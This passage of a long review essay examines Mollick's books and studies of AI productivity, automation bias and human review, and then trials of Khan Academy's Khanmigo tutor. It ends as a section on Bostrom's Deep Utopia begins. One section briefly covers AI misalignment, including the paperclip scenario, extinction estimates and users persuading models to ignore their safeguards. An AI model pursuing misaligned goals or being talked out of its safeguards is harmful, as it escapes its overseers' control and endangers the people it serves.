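Mollick (2026) counts 180 models that are now better than GPT-4 was at its release, including 19 that can run on a modern smartphone. A current model might well solve the brand problem, so the experiment is weak evidence of what AI can do today. It remains more useful as evidence about people, because the consultants could not tell from the AI's output that they had crossed the frontier.

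### Teams and programmers

The Boston experiment tested consultants alone, though they often work in groups. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025), again including Mollick, asked 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop ideas for the company's real product needs in a one-day workshop. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one commercial and one technical specialist. They randomly gave AI to some of the individuals and some of the pairs. Experts then scored the proposals.

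The table gives the gain over people who worked alone without AI. A gain of 0.37 standard deviations would lift an average proposal to about the 64th percentile of that group.

| Group | Gain in quality (standard deviations) | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | About the same |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 16.4% less |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 12.7% less |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Without AI, technical staff proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but both groups produced balanced proposals when they used it. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce proposals in the top tenth, so a manager may still want the second person if the company needs one outstanding product more than a high average.

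The scores measured how good a proposal looked to an expert at the end of a workshop. Nobody made or sold the products, and shoppers have rejected many product ideas that experts liked.

Researchers can follow work further towards a finished product when that product is software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*).

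A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that writing code takes a share s of the time needed to bring out a release, and that AI makes only this part 2.8 times faster. The number of releases per month then rises by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ 2.8).

With s = 36%, the factor is 1.3. If programmers spent about a third of their time writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and testing, a huge gain in coding speed would produce a modest gain in releases. Even infinitely fast coding would raise output by only about 56% unless the other steps also sped up. Users have limited time to try new software, which explains why downloads did not increase.

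This is a reason to be cautious about larger numbers. In June 2026, in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, Mollick (2026) mentioned a study suggesting that coding agents had led to seventeen times more code being written. The extra code is a burden as well as a product, because somebody has to maintain it.

Workers' own impressions are unreliable too. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran an experiment with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks from their own projects. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, and in February 2026 METR said that AI probably now sped such programmers up. But it was struggling to measure the effect, partly because programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Experiments like those Mollick relies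 on will become harder to run as fewer people agree to be in the group without AI.

### From chatbots to agents

*Co-Existence* came out two and a half years after *Co-Intelligence*. In his June post, Mollick explained that he needed a new book rather than a new edition because the old one described a world of chatbots, in which a person prompted, read the answer, corrected it and prompted again. AI companies never meant to stop at chatbots. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the first agents that could really do a programmer's work arrived in late 2025.

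Mollick measures the change with METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes in half its attempts. By his figures, this was four minutes for GPT-4 and 17 hours when he handed in his draft in April 2026, an increase of eight doublings. METR then said its tasks could no longer measure the newest models accurately. Mollick adds that other studies suggest 17 weeks or more. He told Safian more firmly that the newest models can do up to 17 weeks of work entirely on their own. Since 17 hours is already at the limit of what METR can measure, the 17-week figure is best read as a guess.

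Mollick's earlier book described two ways of working with AI. A *centaur* does part of the job and gives the rest to the AI. A *cyborg* passes the work back and forth with the AI until their contributions blend. The new book adds the *conjurer*, who summons agents, gives them a whole task and judges the result.

Few people will fit only one of these categories. In *Mollik's centaurs, cyborgs and conjurers in practice*, Arnold (2026) sorted her own work into them after reading the book. She hands the week's circulars over to AI entirely and gets a briefing back. With interview data for research, she reads everything and does the first round of coding herself, and only then might she let AI help refine the codes. She limits AI's role when she needs to understand the material and not just have a result.

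Mollick similarly kept some of the work on his book *Co-Existence* for himself and gave other tasks to AI. He wrote every chapter draft, then had AI models criticise the chapters and check the facts. He let an agent build the book's website in minutes. For a trailer, he gave GPT-6 Astra the book and a short request. In 45 minutes, it wrote a script, built an animated scene in the 3D program Blender, and added voices and music. He had not known it could use Blender. He rejected one joke and asked for a more cinematic version of a second trailer, but says he never knew exactly how the AI was doing the work.

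Mollick says people still contribute four things: deep knowledge of one field, wide knowledge of many, taste, and *agency*, meaning a willingness to test what AI can do. The trailer is a favourable example for taste because anyone can watch thirty seconds of it and decide whether it is good, and a bad trailer harms nobody. Taste is less help with a tax return or a bridge design, which can look fine and be wrong.

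### Whether a person in the loop still helps

Mollick doubts that his second rule can stay as it is. In his October post he writes that "you can only be in so many loops at once". He also calls conjuring the most powerful way to use AI, but says it carries new risks as people lose control over how the AI gets its results.

*Co-Existence* also warns of *cognitive surrender*. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, two of Mollick's colleagues at Wharton, use the term for accepting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. For *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult a chatbot that was secretly set to get some puzzles right and others wrong. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than those without it when it was right,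 and 15 points lower when it was wrong. About four in five of those who consulted it followed its wrong answers. They also felt more confident than people who worked alone. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback reduced the effect but did not remove it.

People have little reason to try hard at puzzles in an online survey, but professionals make the same mistake with more at stake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

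| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, yet even the best group missed more than half of the planted errors.

People can do a worse job of supervising an AI when the AI is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study that Mollick discusses in *Co-Intelligence*, Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters assess 44 CVs with AI advice of varying quality. Those with the better AI judged the applicants less accurately than those with a poorer one because they stopped paying attention, as people understandably do when they rarely find mistakes.

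Attention is only half of the difficulty, because a reviewer can also spoil answers that were right. Let e be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and repairs, and f the share of right answers that the reviewer changes for the worse. After review, the share of wrong answers is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

Review therefore helps only if c ÷ f is greater than (1 − e) ÷ e. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

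| AI's error rate | Errors caught | Right answers spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 14% |
| 2% | 50% | 5% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 20% | 5% | 6.5% |
| 2% | 20% | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The same reviewer who improves a weak AI makes a strong one nearly three times as unreliable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this pattern in real data when they pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination outperformed people alone when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

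Human review can still be useful. In the last row of the table, the reviewer overrides the AI only when almost certain, and the result is slightly better than no review. Some errors also matter far more than others, so a pharmacist who catches one fatal dose a year may be worth the delay on every other prescription. Agents fail about half the time on the longest tasks they can attempt, so there are many errors to catch, but those tasks also take the longest to check. A person who spends an hour reviewing 17 hours of work can retrace about 6% of it.

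Automated tests, a second AI and random spot checks can fill some of the gap, as can an AI that reports its own uncertainty. When Mollick had the model Fable 5.1 reconstruct Umberto Eco's library from videos and catalogues, it placed about 5,000 books and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown. Reviewers can use such labels to decide what to check, provided the labels are accurate. AI can also catch human errors. Mollick nearly published his October post with "28 months" in the title, but the AI pointed out that he had miscalculated.

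Mollick also worries about the supply of competent reviewers. The News International's *Wharton professor explains why no career is truly AI-proof* reports his view that AI has broken apprenticeship. Juniors used to do dull work for low pay and learned the trade from it. Now they hand the work to AI without the experience to judge the result, and managers wonder why they need interns. He expects that either colleges will have to teach more of what offices used to teach, or companies will have to treat mentoring as real work despite the lost time. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT made homework easier, but grades fell 17%*, he also says that learning needs "desirable difficulties", which a helpful assistant removes. He cites a study of Turkish pupils in which this happened.

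"Be the human in the loop" was good advice when a knowledgeable person could beat GPT-4 at many tasks by reading its answer carefully. It now works mainly for experts doing work they can check easily, and much less well as a general safeguard.

### Catastrophe and the four futures

Mollick addresses the misalignment argument in "Aligning the Alien", the second chapter of *Co-Intelligence*. He retells the story of an AI that pursues its goal of making paper clips until it has killed everyone, and he grants that unaligned superintelligence could cause extinction. He also cites estimates of between 2% and 12% for the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. These come from a 2022 forecasting tournament, in which practised forecasters gave the low figure and AI experts the high one. The two groups put the chance of extinction at about 0.4% and 3%, respectively.

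The chapter then covers more immediate problems, such as biased images, systems whose training reflects the views of the people who rated their answers, and users who persuade a model to ignore its safeguards. In each case, AI fails to do what its makers intended, but fixing these failures would not show that a much more capable system had the right goals, and Mollick offers no argument that it would.

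The last chapter describes four futures. In *As Good as It Gets*, AI stops improving. In *Slow Growth* and *Exponential Growth*, it keeps improving at the pace each name suggests. In *The Machine God*, it surpasses people at almost everything and may go on to improve itself. In Big Think's *Why apathy and fear are the two most useless positions on AI*, Mollick calls *As Good as It Gets* the least likely. He says *The Machine God* deserves "a little time being slightly worried", because serious people worry about it, but he prefers to concentrate on the two growth scenarios. He says *The Machine God* "tends to take agency away from us", since it happens to people without their deciding it.

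This is sensible advice for a manager, who can choose how her department uses AI but not what OpenAI trains next. However, whether an individual can prevent an event has no bearing on how likely it is, and few people think nuclear war is a poor topic for public discussion just because they can't prevent it themselves. Citizens can also vote and governments can regulate, so people have some control over whether the fourth future happens.

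The third future, exponential growth, is also hard to separate from the fourth, the Machine God. Mollick's eight doublings took about three years. At that pace, eight more would turn 17 hours into roughly 4,350, or two years of full-time work, by 2029. Growth might slow before then, and METR's tasks are mostly about software, but a reader who plans for exponential growth is planning for a future that leads to the Machine God unless the growth stops. The evidence in *Co-Existence* makes that outcome harder to dismiss than it was in 2024.

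Mollick thinks an existential threat is unlikely, which Knowledge at Wharton links to his doubt that computers will become sentient. But the misalignment argument does not depend on sentience. He told the same interviewer that he favours "fast regulations", with officials who watch closely and act as harms emerge. Like Hoffman's iterative deployment, this approach fails when a harm is irreversible.

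His tone has shifted more than his priorities. Penn Today's *Five questions for Ethan Mollick* summarises him as calling AI's "apocalyptic" capabilities overrated. In July 2025 he described himself in WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* as "cautiously optimistic" but "very nervous about misuse". In September 2026 he wrote that he did not think people worried about future AI were wrong, but that focusing only on it overlooks how much AI can already do.

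*Co-Existence* ends by contrasting an *eschaton*, the theological word for the end of time, with an escalator. Mollick told Safian that people in Silicon Valley often make plans for the eschaton. He thinks society should take measures to prevent it, and that anyone who believes they are causing it should stop. If it does not come, society will keep riding the escalator through a series of disasters and marvels, and should try to get more of the marvels. His advice to stop could apply to several leaders of AI companies, who have said in public that their technology might kill everyone, but Mollick does not say whether a 10% chance of causing the eschaton counts.

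Mollick repeated his complaint about where attention goes in an interview with Axios on 2 November 2026. According to SocialMag (2026), he said that existential risks deserve to be taken seriously but take up too much of the discussion, leaving too little for foreseeable effects such as those on jobs. He said many of the executives he talks to don't know what to do with AI, though their investors expect savings from it. Most of them don't want full automation, and he doubts that firing staff makes a company more competitive. He would like to hear more from workers and managers and less from technology companies.

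Those are good subjects for debate, but talk of extinction probably doesn't drive them out. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports experiments with 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more. The experiments measured what readers worried about after seeing a headline, not how legislators and company boards divide their time, so a crowded agenda could still do the harm Mollick describes there.

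## Khan's AI tutors and the classroom trials

Mollick's experiments assess finished work, so they don't show whether people learned anything while using AI. That may not matter to a consultant, but pupils have to manage without AI afterwards, at least in exams. Salman Khan claims in *Brave New Words* that AI can teach. Researchers can test this by giving some pupils an AI tutor and then examining all pupils without one. A well-built tutor often teaches about as well as a person if someone makes sure pupils use it, but most pupils ignored Khan's own tutor when schools merely offered it.

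### A tutor for every pupil

Khan started teaching around 2002, when he was a hedge-fund analyst and his cousin Nadia needed help with maths. He taught her by phone and instant message, and was soon tutoring nearly a dozen cousins. The practice software and videos he made for them grew into Khan Academy. Garlikov (2026), in *Review of Brave new words*, quotes the book's ambition to create the kind of tutor "Aristotle was to Alexander the Great". The tutor would know what each pupil understands and what motivates them, and share this with parents and teachers.

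After OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-4, Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in March 2023, a chatbot that asks questions and offers hints but is supposed to withhold the answer. In a TED Talk that year, Khan predicted that AI would bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" (Chalkbeat, *Sal Khan once said AI would revolutionize schools*).

He expects so much from tutoring largely because of a 1984 paper by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported that tutored pupils scored two standard deviations above pupils in ordinary classes. Statisticians write the standard deviation as the Greek letter sigma, so this became known as the *two sigma* claim. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If a class averages 60 marks with a standard deviation of 10, a two-sigma gain would raise the average to 80. When scores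 follow a bell curve, the average tutored pupil beats a share of the comparison class equal to

Φ(d)

where d is the gain in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 2 the share is about 98%. Khan's book gives "roughly the 96th percentile", which is a little low.

Bloom relied on the doctoral research of two of his students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They taught children probability or map-making for about three weeks and then tested them on those topics. Unlike children in the ordinary classes, the tutored children also took regular short tests and corrected their mistakes before moving on. Children who got the same tests and corrections in a full-sized class gained about one standard deviation, so tutoring itself may account for only half of Bloom's two-standard-deviation result.

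Later researchers found much smaller gains. Oreopoulos, in *Teaching Teachers To Use Computer Assisted Learning*, cites a review of 96 randomised trials of human tutoring that found an average gain of 0.37 standard deviations. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, put the average at roughly 0.3 and give a range of 0.05 to 0.20 for maths practice software.

| Kind of help | Gain (standard deviations) | Share of the comparison group that the average pupil then beats |
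|---|---|---|
| Human tutoring, Bloom's claim | 2.0 | 98% |
| Human tutoring, 96 trials | 0.37 | 64% |
| Maths practice software | 0.05–0.20 | 52–58% |

The choice of test explains part of the gap. James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher's 2016 review of 50 studies of older computer tutors found an average gain of about 0.7 standard deviations on tests that researchers or teachers had written to match the lessons, but only about 0.1 on standardised tests. Bloom's students also took tests that matched their lessons.

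A gain of 0.3 is still among the largest that any school programme achieves. The obstacle is the price of intensive human tutoring, often several thousand dollars per pupil per year. An AI tutor would be worth having if it came reasonably close to an ordinary human tutor, even if it fell short of Bloom's figure.

### When pupils use an AI tutor

An AI tutor that simply answers questions can harm learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, the study of Turkish pupils that Mollick cites. Nearly 1,000 high-school pupils took part in maths sessions covering about 15% of the curriculum. Some practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a guarded version that gave hints, and the rest with only their books and notes. Everyone then sat an exam without AI.

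| Pupils practised with | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The percentages are relative, so if pupils without AI averaged 60 marks in the exam, a 17% fall would leave the chatbot users with about 50. In Axios' *Findings from new AI tutor study could shape Bay Area classrooms* (2024), Bastani said that pupils used the chatbot as a crutch and did not seem to realise it. This is awkward for Hoffman's iterative deployment, which relies on users to notice faults and complain. These pupils saw nothing to complain about, and researchers found the harm only by taking the chatbot away and setting an exam.

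The experiment supports Khan's decision to make Khanmigo withhold answers, but it does not show that a guarded tutor improves learning. Pupils who used one did far better on practice problems but no better in the exam. Withholding answers was also not the only difference between the two chatbots. Teachers had written the correct solutions and common mistakes into the guarded tutor's instructions, while the plain chatbot often got the problems wrong.

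Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons, one in a well-run class with plenty of discussion and problem-solving and the other through an AI tutor built for the course, and randomized the order. Students learned about twice as much from the AI lesson, as measured by a test straight afterwards. They also finished sooner, in a median of 49 minutes against 60 for the class, according to John Bailey's half of Bailey and Warner's *AI Tutors*, a debate about Khan's book. The gain is impressive because the class was a good one, but Harvard students are used to working alone, and a test on the same day doesn't measure what they remembered a month later.

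Other developers keep a person in charge. Tutor CoPilot, for example, gives a human tutor suggested replies during an online session. In a trial with 1,800 pupils, those whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. Among pupils with lower-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. Similarly, the weaker half of the Boston consultants gained most from GPT-4.

Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi ran a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). They randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor or an AI model, and an expert tutor checked each of the model's messages before it was sent. Pupils in the AI sessions did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor alone. The tutors approved about three-quarters of the model's drafts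 with little or no change, and several said they had learned new teaching methods from it. Their corrections to the other drafts may have affected the results, so the trial does not show how pupils would do with the model unsupervised.

AI tutors without such supervision have also done well. In eleven Ghanaian schools, pupils who spent two school sessions a week with Rori, a maths tutor on WhatsApp, gained about 0.36 standard deviations more than other pupils. Rori cost about $5 per pupil. The gain was close to the average for human tutoring, though children with few other resources may benefit more from any extra teaching.

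The largest direct comparison, *StudentBench* (September 2026), tested 2,383 people on questions from the GRE, a US graduate school admissions exam, after AI tutoring, human tutoring or none. AI and expert human tutors produced statistically equivalent gains, which is a stronger result than finding no significant difference because it rules out any gap larger than a margin chosen in advance. One AI tutor cost about half a cent for each percentage point of improvement, 918 times less than the $4.81 for a human tutor.

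*StudentBench* also reports that the best AI tutor beat the human average in five of the seven subject areas. This claim needs more caution, because the best of several tutors will often beat an average by luck. The participants were also practising for a test that adults choose to take, which is very different from a remedial maths lesson for twelve-year-olds.

*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of a science tutor for British pupils preparing for their GCSE exams, still describes the evidence from ordinary school science as comparatively sparse. Oreopoulos and Low criticize the earlier school and university trials more sharply. In each trial, a person mediated the conversation, researchers started it for the pupil, or the exchange was limited to text. Those trials show what happens once tutoring is under way, but not whether pupils would start it themselves.

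### Practice without the chatbot

Most of the evidence for Khan Academy's work concerns its practice exercises, which are much older than Khanmigo and don't need a large language model. A pupil solves a set of problems, the software marks them and displays hints that people wrote in advance, and the pupil moves on after showing mastery.

Taryn Eames and colleagues (2026) estimated how much ordinary practice helps by using changes in how much practice teachers assign from one year to the next, a method explained in Khan Academy's *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*. The estimate is sound only if nothing else that raises scores tends to change in the same years, such as a new head teacher who demands both more practice and better lessons. The researchers tested this in several ways. For example, they checked whether reading scores changed along with maths practice, which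 should not affect them.

They found a gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice in a year. Half an hour a week for 36 weeks makes 18 hours, so the expected gain is

18 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.085 standard deviations.

That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd, a respectable gain for half an hour a week. But Chalkbeat reported that low-performing pupils improved little or not at all.

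Khan Academy also lists a randomised trial with about 5,500 pupils in 74 Indian schools, where the gains reached 0.44 to 0.47 standard deviations. Both groups had Khan Academy, but only the treatment group had a member of staff in the computer room who made sure that pupils practised for about an hour a week. The trial therefore measures the effect of this supervision rather than access to Khan Academy.

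Most schools have nobody in that role. Only about one pupil in twenty uses online maths programs as much as their makers recommend, which Laurence Holt, writing in *Education Next*, called "the 5 percent problem". Studies that report large benefits often describe only that minority, and pupils who do everything a teacher asks would probably have done well with a textbook too.

### Khanmigo's first three years

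Khanmigo spread quickly among school authorities. In the *AI Tutors* debate, Khan's critic John Warner puts the number of pupils at 65,000 by March 2024, and CBS News later reported pilots in 266 American school districts. But a district can sign up without its pupils being interested, and Josh Tyrangiel met some unimpressed pupils while reporting for *AI for Good*.

Chalkbeat heard similar things at Hobart High School in Indiana, an early adopter. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher there, liked Khanmigo's encouraging tone, but her pupils found it frustrating because it sometimes made mistakes and would not give them the answer. She has stopped using it. Her district's superintendent, Peggy Buffington, is more positive and says pupils have got much better at asking it questions and can now get help with homework at home.

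In April 2026 Khan told Chalkbeat of Khanmigo that "for a lot of students, it was a non-event", because they hardly used it. He compared it to a teacher who sits at the back of the room and waits for pupils to come over, which most don't do. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said the AI can respond only to what pupils ask, and that pupils are not good at asking questions. She had hoped it would adapt lessons to each child's needs and interests, but said she was not yet seeing a revolution. Khan still expected AI to help, but said his organisation could do most by investing in "the human systems".

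Critics of educational technology enjoyed the interview. Watters (2026), in *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*, reported "very vocal guffaws" and pointed out that Khan had predicted a revolution in personalised learning before he predicted one in AI. Meyer, in *RIP Khanmigo & Edtech Industry Dreams of AI Tutors*, dismissed the whole idea that software could tutor as well as people do. That goes too far, because the trials in Ghana and Britain and the GRE experiment suggest that software can sometimes do so once a conversation is under way, and Khanmigo's trouble was getting one started.

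### The Tennessee trial

Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low measured that trouble in *One Click Away*, which they describe as the largest and longest trial yet of an AI tutor in public schools. They worked with 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. Pupils who were behind in maths already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes in small groups. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to spend this session on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other year groups continued as before, often with rival practice software that had no chatbot.

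The year groups with Khan Academy practised on it for about 30 minutes a week. Their scores rose by 0.06 standard deviations more over a school year than those of the other groups, and by about 0.08 in the second year, when practice increased. The first year's gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The average gain per hour of practice was 0.0072 standard deviations. This is within the range that Eames and colleagues found without AI (0.0047 on average and 0.0086 in the most efficient classrooms), so the scores can be explained without Khanmigo.

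Records of pupils' messages suggest why. In the second year, 96% of pupils sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised. Pupils made mistakes in 56,362 exercise sessions and messaged Khanmigo in 9,362 of them, about 17%. Oreopoulos and Low sorted the messages by type.

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to Khanmigo's own question | 39.4% |
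| A click on a suggested request for help | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort reply, such as "idk" or a demand for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off the subject, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The bare answers might reflect boredom, but an obedient pupil would also type them, since Khanmigo keeps asking questions that have short answers. Few pupils asked a question of their own or explained a step.

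This doesn't mean that Khanmigo is useless to a pupil who talks to it. Suppose that taking its help after every mistake would raise a pupil's score by 0.3 standard deviations a year, as human tutoring does, and that the benefit is proportional to use. A pupil who took the help 17% of the time would gain

0.17 × 0.3 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations.

The trial's yearly estimate has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size. The trial also could not separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the exercises, because pupils received both together. Oreopoulos and Low found that pupils who mastered more skills made more progress, but that those who chatted more did not, after accounting for the number of skills mastered. But pupils chose how much to chat, and those who were struggling may have chatted most.

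Other pupils have shown the same reluctance. A team at Stanford University tried an AI reading tutor with about 350 primary-school children in two districts, according to the university's SCALE Initiative. The children were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions a week, and some had a human helper to encourage them. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) reports that the helpers increased use of the tutor by only one to four minutes a week and that many children never logged on. Carly Robinson, who led the study, said the children never came close to using the tutor enough for the researchers to find out whether it worked.

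Khan drew a more optimistic conclusion from the Tennessee results. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he notes that his organisation did not design or run the trial, and says he wants to "anchor on" 0.14 standard deviations. Oreopoulos and Low report this figure for pupils who took part for the whole second year. They divided the average gain of 0.084 by the share of time that pupils spent in the remedial programme, about 0.6. The calculation is reasonable, but it assumes that pupils got no benefit in the terms after they left the programme. If they kept some, 0.14 is too high. The figure also combines the effects of the exercises and the chatbot, so it provides little evidence about AI tutoring.

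The programme was still cost-effective. A gain of 0.06 standard deviations for about $15 per pupil equals 4 standard deviations per $1,000. Human tutoring that costs $3,000 per pupil and yields a gain of 0.3 gives 0.1 per $1,000, a fortieth as much. But a school cannot increase a pupil's gain by buying that pupil more licences, so a child who is far behind still needs a human tutor.

### The redesign

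Khan disputes that AI tutoring has failed. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he says his "non-event" remark was about the first version, and that Khanmigo worked as intended for pupils who engaged with it. That is believable, but the pupils who chose to engage may have been the ones who needed it least. He also argues that banning AI in schools would widen inequality, because wealthy families will always find tutors for their children.

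The new version of Khanmigo no longer waits for pupils to ask for help. Khan described it to Barshay (2026) in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*. After a wrong answer, Khanmigo appears and offers to work through the problem. A pupil who asks for help before trying a problem gets little more than a hint and some encouragement. Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* adds that Khanmigo now receives data on which earlier skills a pupil has mastered, so that it can suggest revising earlier skills. The organisation planned to give the new version to all its partner districts in summer 2026.

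In January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote in it. Requiring pupils to use an AI tutor after each mistake seemed to work better in a small experiment the two researchers ran with one class in the same district. Pupils who had to use it were more likely to get the next question right, but the benefit on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

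Khan also plans to count answers corrected with Khanmigo's help towards the five correct answers a pupil needs. This would probably increase use, but it could also teach pupils to type whatever ends the conversation soonest, as many already seem to do. The number of chats would then be a poor measure of success.

Khan told Barshay that he does not regret releasing Khanmigo before knowing whether it worked, because it did "no harm" and his team learned from it. The conditions were favourable for iterative deployment, since usage records showed the failure and pupils lost little beyond time. Even so, the company took three years after launch to redesign Khanmigo, and the independent trial came later still.

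### Bailey, Warner and Garlikov

John Bailey and John Warner had argued about AI in schools before the Tennessee results came out. Bailey, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, thinks AI differs from earlier classroom technology, such as books and the internet, because it provides expertise rather than information. He expects models to get better at remembering a pupil's earlier work, detecting frustration in a pupil's voice and adjusting their tone. He also asks critics to compare AI with what schools have now. Many teachers get lesson material of doubtful quality from Pinterest, and human tutoring programmes that did well in small studies have had disappointing results at scale.

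That comparison is fair, and Bailey's forecast that models would improve has held up well. But his evidence was weaker than it looked. Two of the seven studies he lists appear to be the same Harvard experiment, and another reports only that people liked an AI's replies to pupils' mistakes better when expert teachers had advised it.

Warner, who taught writing for more than twenty years, bases his doubts on history. Drawing on Audrey Watters's book *Teaching Machines*, he starts with the psychologist Sidney Pressey, who worked in the 1920s and 1930s on an "Automatic Teacher" that would reward right answers with sweets. B. F. Skinner followed in the 1950s. More recently, Rupert Murdoch's company Amplify lost $1 billion, and IBM spent five years trying to turn Watson into a tutor before giving up in 2017.

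According to Warner, all these systems work in roughly the same way. They place the pupil on a map of skills, present the next exercise, make the pupil do it, measure the result and update the map. He thought the plan would fail when the pupil had to do the exercise, and he quoted the head of the Watson project, who said his team had missed the importance of engagement. Warner also noted that Khan had launched Khanmigo only 14 months before *Brave New Words* came out, which left no time to gather proper data on how pupils used it.

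Warner was right about engagement, and Khan has more or less said so. Warner's other claims are weaker. He wrote that a language model lacks the judgement to work out why a pupil has gone wrong, but the expert tutors in the Eedi trial approved most of what a model wrote to pupils who had just made a mistake. His objection to instant feedback is strongest for his own subject, writing, because a pupil writing an essay may need to be stuck for a while. The trials of maths, physics and GRE questions cannot settle whether an AI that removes this difficulty does harm.

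Rick Garlikov, an independent scholar, reviewed the book in the same month as the "non-event" interview and accepts its main claim. He believes that AI can give every child with internet access an excellent tutor, if developers refine it enough, and that this would be a revolution. He disagrees with Khan about what counts as a Socratic question and about what motivates pupils. These disagreements matter because Khanmigo's design depends on asking Socratic questions, and the Tennessee pupils mostly declined to answer them.

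### The dangers Khan discusses

Khan presents the dangers of AI in education as manageable. He discusses cheating, biased or false answers, the collection of children's data and the safety of their conversations with a chatbot. One of his suggestions for preventing cheating is to have pupils write in class while the teacher watches. Garlikov points out that this does not help with online courses.

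Khan argues that the remaining data dangers are the same ones that existed before generative AI. Garlikov extends this argument to most of the worries about AI in schools. He says parents have always helped with homework, and he recalls school science projects with electron-microscope images that no eleven-year-old could have made alone. But he concedes that computers multiply whatever people do with them, and that destruction is usually easier than construction, so multiplying both can add more harm than good. Scale also matters for cheating, since a parent can write essays for one family but a free chatbot can write them for a whole school. Chalkbeat cites a Pew survey in which most American teenagers said that cheating with AI was at least somewhat common at their school.

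Khan Academy can restrict its own chatbot but not the others that pupils use. The Turkish experiment suggests that pupils who get answers from an ordinary chatbot will learn less, and a pupil who can't get an answer from Khanmigo can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab. A restricted tutor therefore protects pupils only if they are willing to use it, or if teachers set work that pupils must do without AI.

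Khan does not address the misalignment argument in *Brave New Words*. He came closest to discussing catastrophe in his 2023 TED Talk, weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He warned that a pause would slow down people who follow rules, while criminals and totalitarian governments would press ahead and end up with better AI. Hoffman makes much the same case against restrictions. This argument is about misuse and assumes that whoever builds the better AI can control it.

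## Bostrom's thought experiment on purpose after superintelligence

In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom also assumes that people can control AI, but he does so openly, so that he can ask what people would do all day, and whether anything would give their lives meaning, if superintelligence arrived safely and they governed it well. These questions can't be answered with trials or trend curves, so readers have to judge whether each step of his argument follows and whether they share his views about what is valuable.

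The book is a week of lectures by an older, fictional Bostrom, with interruptions from students and fables about a fox and a space heater that inherits a fortune. Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia* quotes the first lecture, which compares the thought experiment to a "philosophical particle accelerator". Bostrom uses extreme conditions to find out what values consist of, much as physicists smash particles together to find out what they are made of. For example, a surgeon's job brings her money, respect, the use of a skill and the knowledge that she has helped someone. She may not know which she cares about most until she imagines losing them one at a time.

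### From the end of work to the post-instrumental condition

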